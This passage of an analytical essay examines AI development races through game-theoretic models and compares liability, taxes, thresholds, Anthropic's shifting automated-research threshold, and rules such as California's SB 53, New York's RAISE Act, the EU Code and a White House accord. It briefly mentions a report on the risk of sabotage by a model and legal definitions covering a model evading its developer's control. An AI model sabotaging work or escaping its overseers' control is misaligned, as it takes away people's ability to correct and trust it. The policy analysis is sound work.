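Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which is also roughly the payoff it would get. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It will leave the leader alone as long as

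$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)s, \quad\text{or}\quad s \le \Delta/e$$

So the leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least *e*. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is 0.6 and the second team's is 0.3. If both teams chose full safety, the leader would still win without a disaster, and would get 1 while the second team got 0.5. Both would prefer this outcome, but it would not last without enforcement, because the second team could reduce its safety to just under 0.7, win the race and raise its own payoff from 0.5 to nearly 0.7.

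Both teams know the exact probability of disaster here and have calculated perfectly. Giving them better forecasts would not help, and Armstrong and colleagues found that giving them more information about capabilities can make matters worse. These are the probabilities of disaster from their formulas:

| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
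|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The top row illustrates why ignorance helps. A team that knows nothing about capabilities gives itself a 50% chance of winning. If it reduces its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises by five percentage points. But it also adds a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain, so it has no reason to reduce safety. A team that knows it is just behind a rival does have a reason, because a small reduction is likely to put it ahead.

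More information sometimes reduces the danger. In the third row, capability varies little and recklessness matters a lot. A team that knows only its own capability will take large risks if that capability is low, but if all the teams can see each other's capability, a leader who is comfortably ahead can be careful. The number of teams also matters. With five teams at full enmity, the danger is high whatever they know.

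In the model, the race is a single event with one winner, and only the winner's safety affects the danger. In practice, frontier developers release new AI systems every few months, several developers earn money at once, and any of them could have an accident. If a rival cuts corners this year, they can also punish it by cutting corners next year, which the teams in the model cannot do.

### What rivals should know about each other

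In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study a similar race between states for a dangerous military technology. They find that more decisive races, in which a small lead in performance greatly increases the probability of victory, are usually more dangerous. Armstrong's model is an extreme case because even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

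According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, disclosure in the later model makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but gives them more reason to take risks if they discover they are close. Publishing a ranking of American frontier developers would therefore be risky if they are as close together as Amodei says. It would be more likely to reduce competition in a race where one company was years ahead, especially if second place still brought large rewards.

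In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more favourable view of transparency by modelling two firms that respond to each other over time. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

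Sometimes the fear of disaster is enough to make selfish firms slow down. In the simplest version the risk has a constant rate *λ* above the threshold. If *a* is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they race side by side, keeping to the safe pace is worth at least as much to them as racing when

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)\,a$$

The right-hand side is the growth developers give up by slowing down. If racing increases profits by 20% a year and the safe pace is half of full speed, they give up ten percentage points of growth a year. They would then prefer the safe pace only if the risk of disaster were at least about 10% a year.

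At 5% a year, both firms would earn more on average by racing, so they would reject an agreement to slow down even if someone enforced it for free. They count only their own lost profits, and the harm to everyone else is an externality. An agreement among developers cannot correct this, because it leaves out the other people who would benefit from a slowdown. Somebody has to represent those people or make the firms pay for the harm they risk causing.

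In the full model, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, either equilibrium is possible, and the firms may race only because each expects the other to. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast progress does not remove the racing equilibrium.

Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that uses a model internally can build up a lead before its rival finds out and responds. If safety advances at half speed, a firm that secretly works at full speed for four months gains the equivalent of two months of full-speed work over a rival that keeps to the safe pace. The temptation to do this grows with the time a firm can keep it secret.

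The two results on information are compatible. In Armstrong's model, teams learn who is ahead just before a single, final choice, so they can use that knowledge only to judge how much risk they must take to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has stopped cooperating while they can still respond. A rule could let developers know whether their rivals are cooperating without revealing much about who is ahead. For example, an inspector could confirm that each company is within a limit without publishing how close it is to its rivals.

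Other recent models make different assumptions about who bears the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which only the reckless company bears it. A company that develops unsafely advances 1.5 units a round instead of 1. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so a company that always does so gains about 4.5 extra units, but each unsafe round raises the chance that it will lose everything at the end. If a real developer's model caused a disaster, its rivals and the public would bear part of the damage, so the developer has less reason to be careful than the companies in the game.

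*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. In the model, self-interest can favour a moratorium if the harm from losing control exceeds the benefit of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also has two players, with identical prospects, and acknowledges that the real race may have more. The restriction to two players is a serious limitation of all these models. A firm with one rival knows who is responsible when the race speeds up, but with three or four American companies and several Chinese ones, it may not know who abandoned restraint first. If it slows down because one competitor has, another may take the lead.

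### Telling the failures apart

If a developer would comply if it were certain that all the others would, as in Regan's table, the failure is one of coordination. The companies need a common standard, a starting date and good reason to expect one another to keep to them. Heavy penalties would add little, because no developer wants to cheat when the others comply.

If a developer would still cheat, the problem is its incentives, and a common standard will not be enough. The rule has to make cheating unprofitable, which requires a way to detect it and a penalty larger than the gain. In the earlier example, the second team gained almost 0.2 by undercutting the leader. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to be about 0.4.

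If developers disagree about whether the safeguard is worth having, the failure may come from poor judgement. Penalties for cheating would not help anyone decide where to set the standard. Independent reviewers, shared evidence and a requirement for more than one approval are better suited to correcting poor judgement, though they will not stop a company that knows the danger and goes ahead for profit.

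Real disputes mix these failures, and disagreement about the risk can determine which one a company faces. Suppose that, of the two firms that prefer the safe pace only if the risk is above 10% a year, one estimates the risk at 30% and the other at 3%. The first would gladly sign an agreement to slow down. The second would expect the agreement to reduce its profit, so it would stay out or, if pressed to sign, be tempted to cheat. If the risk really is 30%, better evidence might change the second firm's mind. If the risk is 3%, better evidence would change the first firm's mind instead, and only a rule made on behalf of the public would slow either firm down.

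## What rule-makers must know so that developers need not

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how people can respond sensibly to facts they have never heard of. If a tin mine closes, or an inventor finds a profitable new use for tin, less tin remains for everyone else and its price rises. A can manufacturer on another continent then uses less tin without knowing which event happened. The price summarises knowledge scattered among thousands of people, and the manufacturer can act on the price alone.

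Prices help a frontier developer in the same way. The price of computing power reflects the supply of chips, the cost of electricity and what other customers would pay, so a developer can plan a training run without studying power stations. But the price doesn't reflect the risk that someone will use the finished model to break into a hospital's network. Nobody has to buy the hospital's consent to bear this externality, so its likely losses never enter the developer's costs.

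One remedy would be to create the missing prices, but there would be a great many of them. The economist Leonid Hurwicz studied how much information people must exchange to reach an outcome that nobody could improve without making someone else worse off. For ordinary trade, under certain conditions, no mechanism can do this with less information than a competitive market uses. If 100 people exchange one good for money, the market needs 100 numbers: one price and the amounts that 99 of them buy or sell, since the last amount follows from the rest. If each person's activity also affected each of the others, pricing every effect separately would take 100 × 99 = 9,900 more prices.

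Hurwicz also showed that people may gain by sending false messages. A regulator who asks developers what a safeguard would cost has this problem, because the developers know the answer best and profit from exaggerating it.

A coordinated rule gives developers one instruction in place of thousands of missing prices. Someone still has to work out what that instruction should be, and who does this depends on the kind of rule.

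### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose two developers each have a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that does $50 billion of damage, so the expected harm from each model is $50 million. A safeguard that removes the danger would cost the first developer $30 million and the second, whose systems are harder to adapt, $80 million. On these figures, only the first developer should install it.

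With a fixed threshold, the government requires the safeguard for every model above a certain level of ability, so each developer only has to know whether its model exceeds that level. But the government has to know the size of the danger and the typical cost of removing it. Because it does not know each company's costs, it makes the second developer spend $30 million more than the safeguard is worth.

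The government could instead tax each developer 50 million dollars for running the model without the safeguard. The first developer would install the safeguard and the second would pay the tax. To set the tax, the government has to know the expected harm but not what the safeguard costs either company. The tax then serves as a price in Hayek's sense, except that an official has to calculate it.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The government does not have to estimate the danger in advance, because developers estimate it themselves. If they estimate it correctly and could pay for an accident, they make the same choices as under the tax.

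Under a general duty of care, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. After an accident, a court has to work out how likely the harm looked beforehand and what it would have cost to prevent. The developer has to predict what the court will think reasonable. Copying other companies' precautions may not be enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives an American example from 1932. Although most tugboats had no working radio receiver, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached the duty by not fitting one, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

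| Instrument | What the government must know beforehand | What the developer must know | What a court must find out after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The danger, the typical cost of reducing it, and which models pose it | Whether its model is above the threshold | Whether the developer complied |
| Tax on risk | The danger each model poses | Its own cost of reducing the danger | Whether the developer paid |
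| Strict liability | Very little | The danger its model poses and its own cost of reducing it | Who caused the harm and how large it was |
| Duty of care | Very little | Which precautions a court would consider reasonable | All of this, as it appeared before the accident |

None of these instruments requires a developer to forecast how rivals and governments will react to its decision. So even strict liability, which leaves the most work to developers, requires much less of them than calculating global consequences individually would.

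*Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow, compares the costs of making and applying two kinds of law. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, before people act, while courts fix the content of a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, afterwards. A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more each time somebody has to interpret it. Rules are therefore better for situations that come up often in much the same form, and standards for rare and varied ones. Judged by these costs alone, frontier AI seems to suit standards, because a handful of companies make a few major decisions a year about models that differ from all earlier ones. But a standard that courts apply after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it.

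### A price or a limit

A government that acts in advance can set a price on risk or a limit on it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the regulator is unsure of a company's costs. His result, applied to the amount of protection a company provides, is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,(B'' + C'')}{2\,C''^2}$$

- *Δ* is the expected advantage of a price over a limit. If it is negative, the limit is better.
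- *σ²* is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of protection.
- *B″* is the rate at which the benefit of one more unit changes as protection increases. It is negative when each unit does less good than the one before.
- *C″* is the rate at which marginal cost rises as protection increases.

Suppose that marginal cost turns out to be either 2 higher or 2 lower than the regulator expected, so that *σ²* = 4, and that *C″* = 1. A limit keeps protection where the regulator set it. Under a price, a company with unexpectedly high costs provides 2 units less protection and one with low costs provides 2 units more. This flexibility saves 2 in costs on average. But the public loses more when protection falls short than it gains when there is extra. If *B″* = −3, the average loss is 6, so the limit is better by 4. If *B″* = −0.5, the average loss is only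 1, and the price is better by 1:

$$\frac{4(-3+1)}{2} = -4 \qquad\qquad \frac{4(-0.5+1)}{2} = +1$$

Firm limits work better than prices where harm rises steeply once protection falls below some point. Security around model weights may be one such case, if slightly weaker defences would let in a whole class of attackers. Prices suit dangers that grow more evenly, such as spam, where twice as many messages do roughly twice the harm.

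Anyone who argues for a limit rather than a price because the stakes are enormous also has to show that the danger accelerates. If every unit of protection reduced the probability of a catastrophe by one percentage point, *B″* would be zero and the price would be better by 2, however terrible the catastrophe.

Weitzman's model fits AI badly in several ways. Its regulator can measure what it prices or limits, such as tonnes of sulphur from a chimney, but nobody can measure the risk from an AI model that way. Weitzman also approximates costs and benefits with smooth curves near the regulator's best guess, whereas the danger from AI might jump at some unknown level of ability. His comparison also assumes that surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about benefit.

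In a race between developers, the two surprises probably do go together. When rivals are close, a safeguard that slows a company down costs it more, but the rush also makes the safeguard more valuable to the public. A price would then let companies cut back on protection just when people most needed it. In the formula, a price's advantage over a limit falls by the covariance of the two surprises divided by *C″*. With a covariance of 2, the price's advantage in the second example changes from +1 to −1, so the limit is better there too.

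### Harms too large to pay for

Liability may avoid these difficulties by leaving the estimates to developers, who know their models best. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations that determine whether liability is better than regulation: whether private parties know more about the risk than the authorities, whether they could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. Developers' knowledge of their models favours liability, and so do running costs, because courts act only when someone is harmed. But the harm from a very large AI accident could exceed what a developer can pay, and victims of a cyberattack may never learn whose model the attackers used.

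In the earlier example, the first developer should spend 30 million dollars to eliminate a one in 1,000 chance of a 50-billion-dollar accident. If the company is worth only 10 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected payment falls from 50 million to 10 million. If victims could also prove their case only half the time, the expected payment would be 5 million. In either case the safeguard costs more than the developer expects to pay for the accident, so the developer would decline it even with a perfect estimate of the danger.

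Regulators know too little and liability deters too little, so either regulation or liability could turn out to be better. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both is generally best. A regulator can then set a minimum standard it is sure of, and the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to deal with dangers that only they can see.

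In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that a duty of care is too weak. A victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer neglected, and there may be none if nobody knows how to make a powerful model safe. Weil would therefore apply strict liability to the training and deployment of the most advanced systems, as courts already do for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

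The usual legal test for strict liability could exclude accidents caused by the everyday use of AI. According to Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, courts generally require an activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous. He considers this a mistake because it exempts every common activity, no matter how dangerous. Very few companies train frontier models, but more than a billion people use AI. A court that followed the test might impose strict liability for an accident during training but not for one that the same model caused in an office.

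Strict liability also does nothing about catastrophes that bankrupt the developer or leave no courts to hear a lawsuit. Weil's solution is to collect the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something much worse. Say a weakness in a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does 100 million dollars of damage, and a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does a trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is also 100 million dollars, but nobody could ever recover it. To make the developer take it into account, a court that hears the smaller case has to add

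$$\frac{100\ \text{million}}{0.01} = 10\ \text{billion dollars}$$

in punitive damages. Weil would concentrate these damages on accidents whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely, so that developers could not avoid them with superficial fixes.

The proposal is ingenious, but it leaves the hardest estimate, the probability of the catastrophe, to the court. If the judge thinks that probability was one in 1,000, the award rises to 100 billion dollars, which the developer may again be unable to pay. American courts also usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. This award would be 100 times the victim's compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above about nine times the compensation would be constitutional.

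Weil would also make developers carry liability insurance. Because insurers would have to pay claims, they would have good reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. But insurers usually base prices on past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. The American nuclear industry has a similar problem. Kierans and colleagues report that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a reactor accident at the most insurance the industry can get. Victims get paid quickly, but the cap doesn't limit the damage. With a cap of 15 billion dollars, the developer in the earlier example would expect to pay only 15 million, and would again refuse the 30-million-dollar safeguard. This is probably why a cap needs regulation as well. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering the cap as a reward to AI companies that obtain federal certification of their safety practices.

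In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, builds on Weil's analysis and proposes that the government insure developers against the catastrophes that private insurers will not cover. Developers would have to join and pay fees according to their risk. To set the fees, the government would survey experts, including the developers themselves, using a scoring method designed to reward honest and careful answers. Developers would pay before any disaster, so the scheme does not depend on courts still functioning afterward. The fees would act as a tax on risk, and the survey would gather scattered knowledge the way a market would. But the survey cannot gather knowledge that nobody has, and if most experts share a mistaken view, their honest answers will produce the wrong fee.

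### The difficulty of writing a threshold

A fixed threshold is the easiest of the four instruments for developers to follow, but whoever writes it must do much of the work it saves them. The simplest kind is based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers know how much compute they will use before they start training, and inspectors can check the amount.

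But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and training keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, then after two years a developer needs only a ninth of the compute to reach the same ability, and a model as dangerous as those the rule was meant to catch falls far below the threshold. The EU closes this gap by adding a standard to the rule, which lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold if they have equivalent capabilities. Kierans and colleagues find it largely unclear what would lead the Commission to use this power, so a developer below the threshold has to guess whether its model will be designated.

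The alternative is to define the dangerous ability directly, as Anthropic has tried to do for automated AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, which is a sensible way to handle a threshold that nobody can measure well. Anthropic has since defined the threshold in three different ways.

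| Version and date | When research counts as dramatically accelerated | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Could refer to overall progress or to researchers' productivity |
| 3.1, 2 April | Progress is, or Anthropic expects it to be, twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation | A company whose progress was steady could meet it |
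| 3.4, 8 July | Progress is also twice the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic ever achieved without such help | Still requires an estimate of progress without AI |

The seemingly precise wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) can be read in two very different ways. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, multiplying "effective" compute by 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years of progress in one would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

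Researchers would have to speed up even more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally to finding better algorithms. If experiments get no more computing power, tripling the pace takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she guesses that doubling overall progress now requires speeding researchers up about tenfold. A company whose researchers were twice as productive would therefore have crossed the threshold on one reading of the February text and be far below it on the other.

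In the April version, Anthropic chose overall progress and added that the threshold is also met if it has models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A test based on replacement alone would be met late. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

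The July version changed the result for companies whose progress is steady. Suppose a developer's best pace without AI was 10 units a year, but it would now have slowed to 5 without AI because the easy discoveries were gone. With AI, it still manages 10. That meets the April test, which requires twice the pace the developer would now have without AI. To meet the July test, it would have to reach 20, twice its best pace without AI. Anthropic's reason for the change is that steady progress gives little cause to expect an explosion. In the same document, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

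The July text did not end the disagreement. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in August that the threshold had not been met, but that it was less confident of this than before. Zinner says most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the same view of the July models. Early in November, Cotra read METR's public assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic declared it met. Some of the difference comes from three months of further progress. But Anthropic also told investors that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

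The deepest problem is that the definition depends on a counterfactual, so better measurement would not remove it. To apply the definition, Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would now be progressing without AI, which it cannot measure directly. This is still easier than estimating how a training run will affect the whole world, since most of the evidence is inside one company. A legislature that wrote the same threshold into law would have to make this estimate for every developer, with far less data.

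### When the work is worth doing

Writing a rule can still be worth the effort, because a legislator does it once and many developers then use the result. Under Kaplow's argument, a rule that costs *F* more to write than a standard but saves *k* each time someone applies it becomes cheaper after *F*/*k* decisions. Suppose a threshold costs 18 million dollars more to write than a duty of care, and saves 0.9 million in legal advice and analysis per decision. It pays for itself after 20 decisions. Five developers that each make four major decisions a year would reach that number in 12 months. If the threshold needs two revisions at 3 million dollars each, it takes about 27 decisions, or 16 months. A threshold that needed a complete rewrite every few months would never pay for itself on these figures.

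That calculation counts only the effort of reaching decisions, not their quality. Rules have another advantage, because lawmakers can write them in public, where other people can find the mistakes. Readers pointed out the ambiguity in Anthropic's February wording, and the company corrected it within six weeks. METR could compare Anthropic's own figures with the threshold because the threshold was published. A forecast kept inside the company would have had no such readers, and the next developer to face the same question would have had to start again.

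Public correction works less well when the author of a rule also has to obey it. In July, Anthropic revised its threshold to make it harder to meet, a few weeks before a risk report in which the company came very close to it. The company had a reasonable argument for the change, and its declaration in November suggests it was not trying to escape its own rule. Still, outsiders could have trusted the revision more easily if an independent body had made it.

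Correction also depends on someone noticing that a rule has failed, and developers who have been told what to check may stop looking for anything else. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that important safety problems persisted despite formal compliance because officials and companies overlooked uncomfortable facts. A threshold for AI should therefore come with a duty to report dangers that it misses. When a catastrophe would be irreversible, correcting the rule afterwards is too late, so a legislator who is unsure where the danger begins should set the threshold low and raise it as evidence comes in.

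Developers hold most of that evidence. Anthropic had METR leave the company's forecasts for future models out of the published assessment, though Anthropic's November decision rested partly on what it expected from those models. Legislators who want to set a sound threshold for automated research may first have to pass a law requiring companies to hand over such forecasts.

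## What current and proposed AI rules require developers to assess

The rules now in force leave most thresholds to developers. Lawmakers choose which companies and harms to cover, and each company writes a safety framework for those harms and must then follow it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. Under all nine, developers adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. The nine differ in which harms they cover and who checks the assessment.

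The table sets out four of the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |
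| Harms counted | One incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage | The same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking by models |
| Assessment | Catastrophic risk, using the company's own thresholds | The same, described "in detail" | Likelihood and severity of each systemic risk | Monitoring of abilities and alignment |
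| Who judges | The developer; the Attorney General can sue | The developer; a new state office can add reporting duties; the Attorney General can sue | The developer, then the EU's AI Office | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

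### California and New York

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to an incident of the size given in the table. The definition covers only contributions made by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of the model's developer or user.

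The law specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely it must be. Each company sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model could pose such a risk. If two companies both estimated a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, one could withhold its model and the other could release it. Both would comply as long as they followed their own frameworks and described the risk honestly.

Under California's SB 53, information from a model does not count as a catastrophic risk if people can already find it, in much the same form, from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore use a library book as the baseline, but not a rival's chatbot. This rules out the common argument that a model adds little risk because rival models already provide the same information. The exemption was a concession to the bill's opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly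 Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill's backers also responded to their objections by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

The higher revenue threshold matters because a new company can raise billions from investors before it sells much. Such a company could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and would have to report serious incidents but not write a framework or publish an assessment of catastrophic risk. The law's penalties also apply only to large developers.

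New York copied most of California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same exemption for information. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers it oversees. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the office can demand further reports to improve safety and transparency. It could therefore ask for estimates that the legislature didn't anticipate.

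New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's act. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the changes cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million, where the earlier version allowed $10 million, and each later one $3 million, down from $30 million.

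California and New York require developers to disclose to what extent outside evaluators helped assess a model, but don't require them to use any. CSIS reports that New York's original bill required outside evaluation, but the signed version did not. California legislators added the requirement to their bill in July 2025 and later removed it. Illinois included it in a bill approved in 2026.

### The European Union

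The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a procedure for assessing these risks. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show the AI Office that they comply with the Act.

Signatories to the Code must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. They must also look for other dangers, and the Code's examples include risks to democratic processes, public mental health and economic security, and risks from concentrated power. These risks can qualify even if they would not kill 50 people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property.

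The developer estimates the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk it identifies, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justifies that decision to the AI Office. It must also anticipate future risks. A sample framework by METR (2025) for companies following the Code includes a section where a company estimates when its models will reach higher risk tiers.

According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip independent outside evaluation under the Code if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to an existing model that has already been shown to comply. The evidence includes similar scores on standard tests. Developers can also be exempt from publishing summaries for models that are "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

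This provision differs from the marginal-risk clauses in companies' own frameworks, such as OpenAI's. Under the Code, developers must compare their model with one that passed, so a competitor's recklessness does not exempt them. A developer will rarely know enough about a rival's model to prove the similarity, so the provision should mostly help companies that release small variations on their own models.

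Larger possible fines also give European officials more influence. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### One model in California and Europe

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ to train it further, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶. California's law covers the model only because the later training counts toward its threshold, while the model would pass the EU's lower threshold after pretraining alone. The company can work out from its own records whether each law applies.

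Its tests then show that the model is good at breaking into hospital networks. The company expects criminals to use it for 100 attacks a year, each doing $20 million of damage, for a total of $2 billion a year. It also estimates a 1% chance each year that the model, running without supervision, will carry out a single attack that does $2 billion of damage. The expected damage from that risk is $20 million a year.

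Under California's definition, only the unsupervised attack can count as a catastrophic risk, because people direct the other attacks and no single one is large enough. The definition therefore covers 1% of the expected damage. Legislators had reasons to keep it narrow. Ordinary criminal law and lawsuits already deal with smaller crimes, and a single enormous disaster may do more damage than anyone can repair or pay for. But a developer that considered only the risks that meet this definition would ignore nearly all the damage it expected its model to do.

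The European Code would require the company to consider the human-directed attacks too, because together they could cause large-scale harm. The company would then have to look for manipulation and other effects on society unrelated to hospitals.

After both laws have settled what they can, the company still has to estimate:

- whether its tests have found everything the model can do;
- how likely an unsupervised attack is, and how much damage it would do;
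- how well its safeguards will work against people who are trying to get round them;
- how dangerous the model is while only its own staff use it, which it must summarise for Californian officials every three months;
- for Europe, the likelihood and severity of every other systemic risk it finds;
- for Europe, when one of its later models will reach a higher tier of risk.

These estimates are hard to make, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show how easily a capable company can get them wrong. But they all concern the company's own models and the people who might misuse them, so the company can learn more by testing, investigating incidents or watching what users do. Neither regime requires it to predict whether a competitor will respond by releasing a similar model sooner.

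### The White House Accord

The Accord deals more with who should check a developer's work than with what the developer must find out. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The signatories accepted outside auditing, which California and New York had dropped.

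The weakness is that the auditor only has to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", in the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A filter designed to stop 70% of requests for help with chemical weapons would meet that test if the auditor confirmed that it stopped 70%. The auditor does not have to ask whether 70% is enough, and the Accord sets no minimum.

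The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually set such minimums. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Earlier, in August, the federal government and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models. Officials kept its text private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, so outsiders cannot tell which questions it settles and which it leaves to developers.

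### How good the companies' frameworks are

American law mostly holds developers to their own frameworks, so what they must assess depends largely on what those frameworks contain. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a research organisation. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from established practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. The study published all 780 scores, with the reasons for each and the passages it was based on.

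Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on each criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

Copying each other's best practices would help companies much less with estimating risk than with governance. The median governance score was 20%, and a company that combined the best practices would have scored 75%. For risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17% and the combined best only 28%. Companies can adopt risk officers and audit committees from banking, but nobody has an established method for estimating the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. Lawmakers have left that estimate to developers, although risk analysis and evaluation is the whole industry's weakest area.

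Stelling and colleagues found other large gaps:

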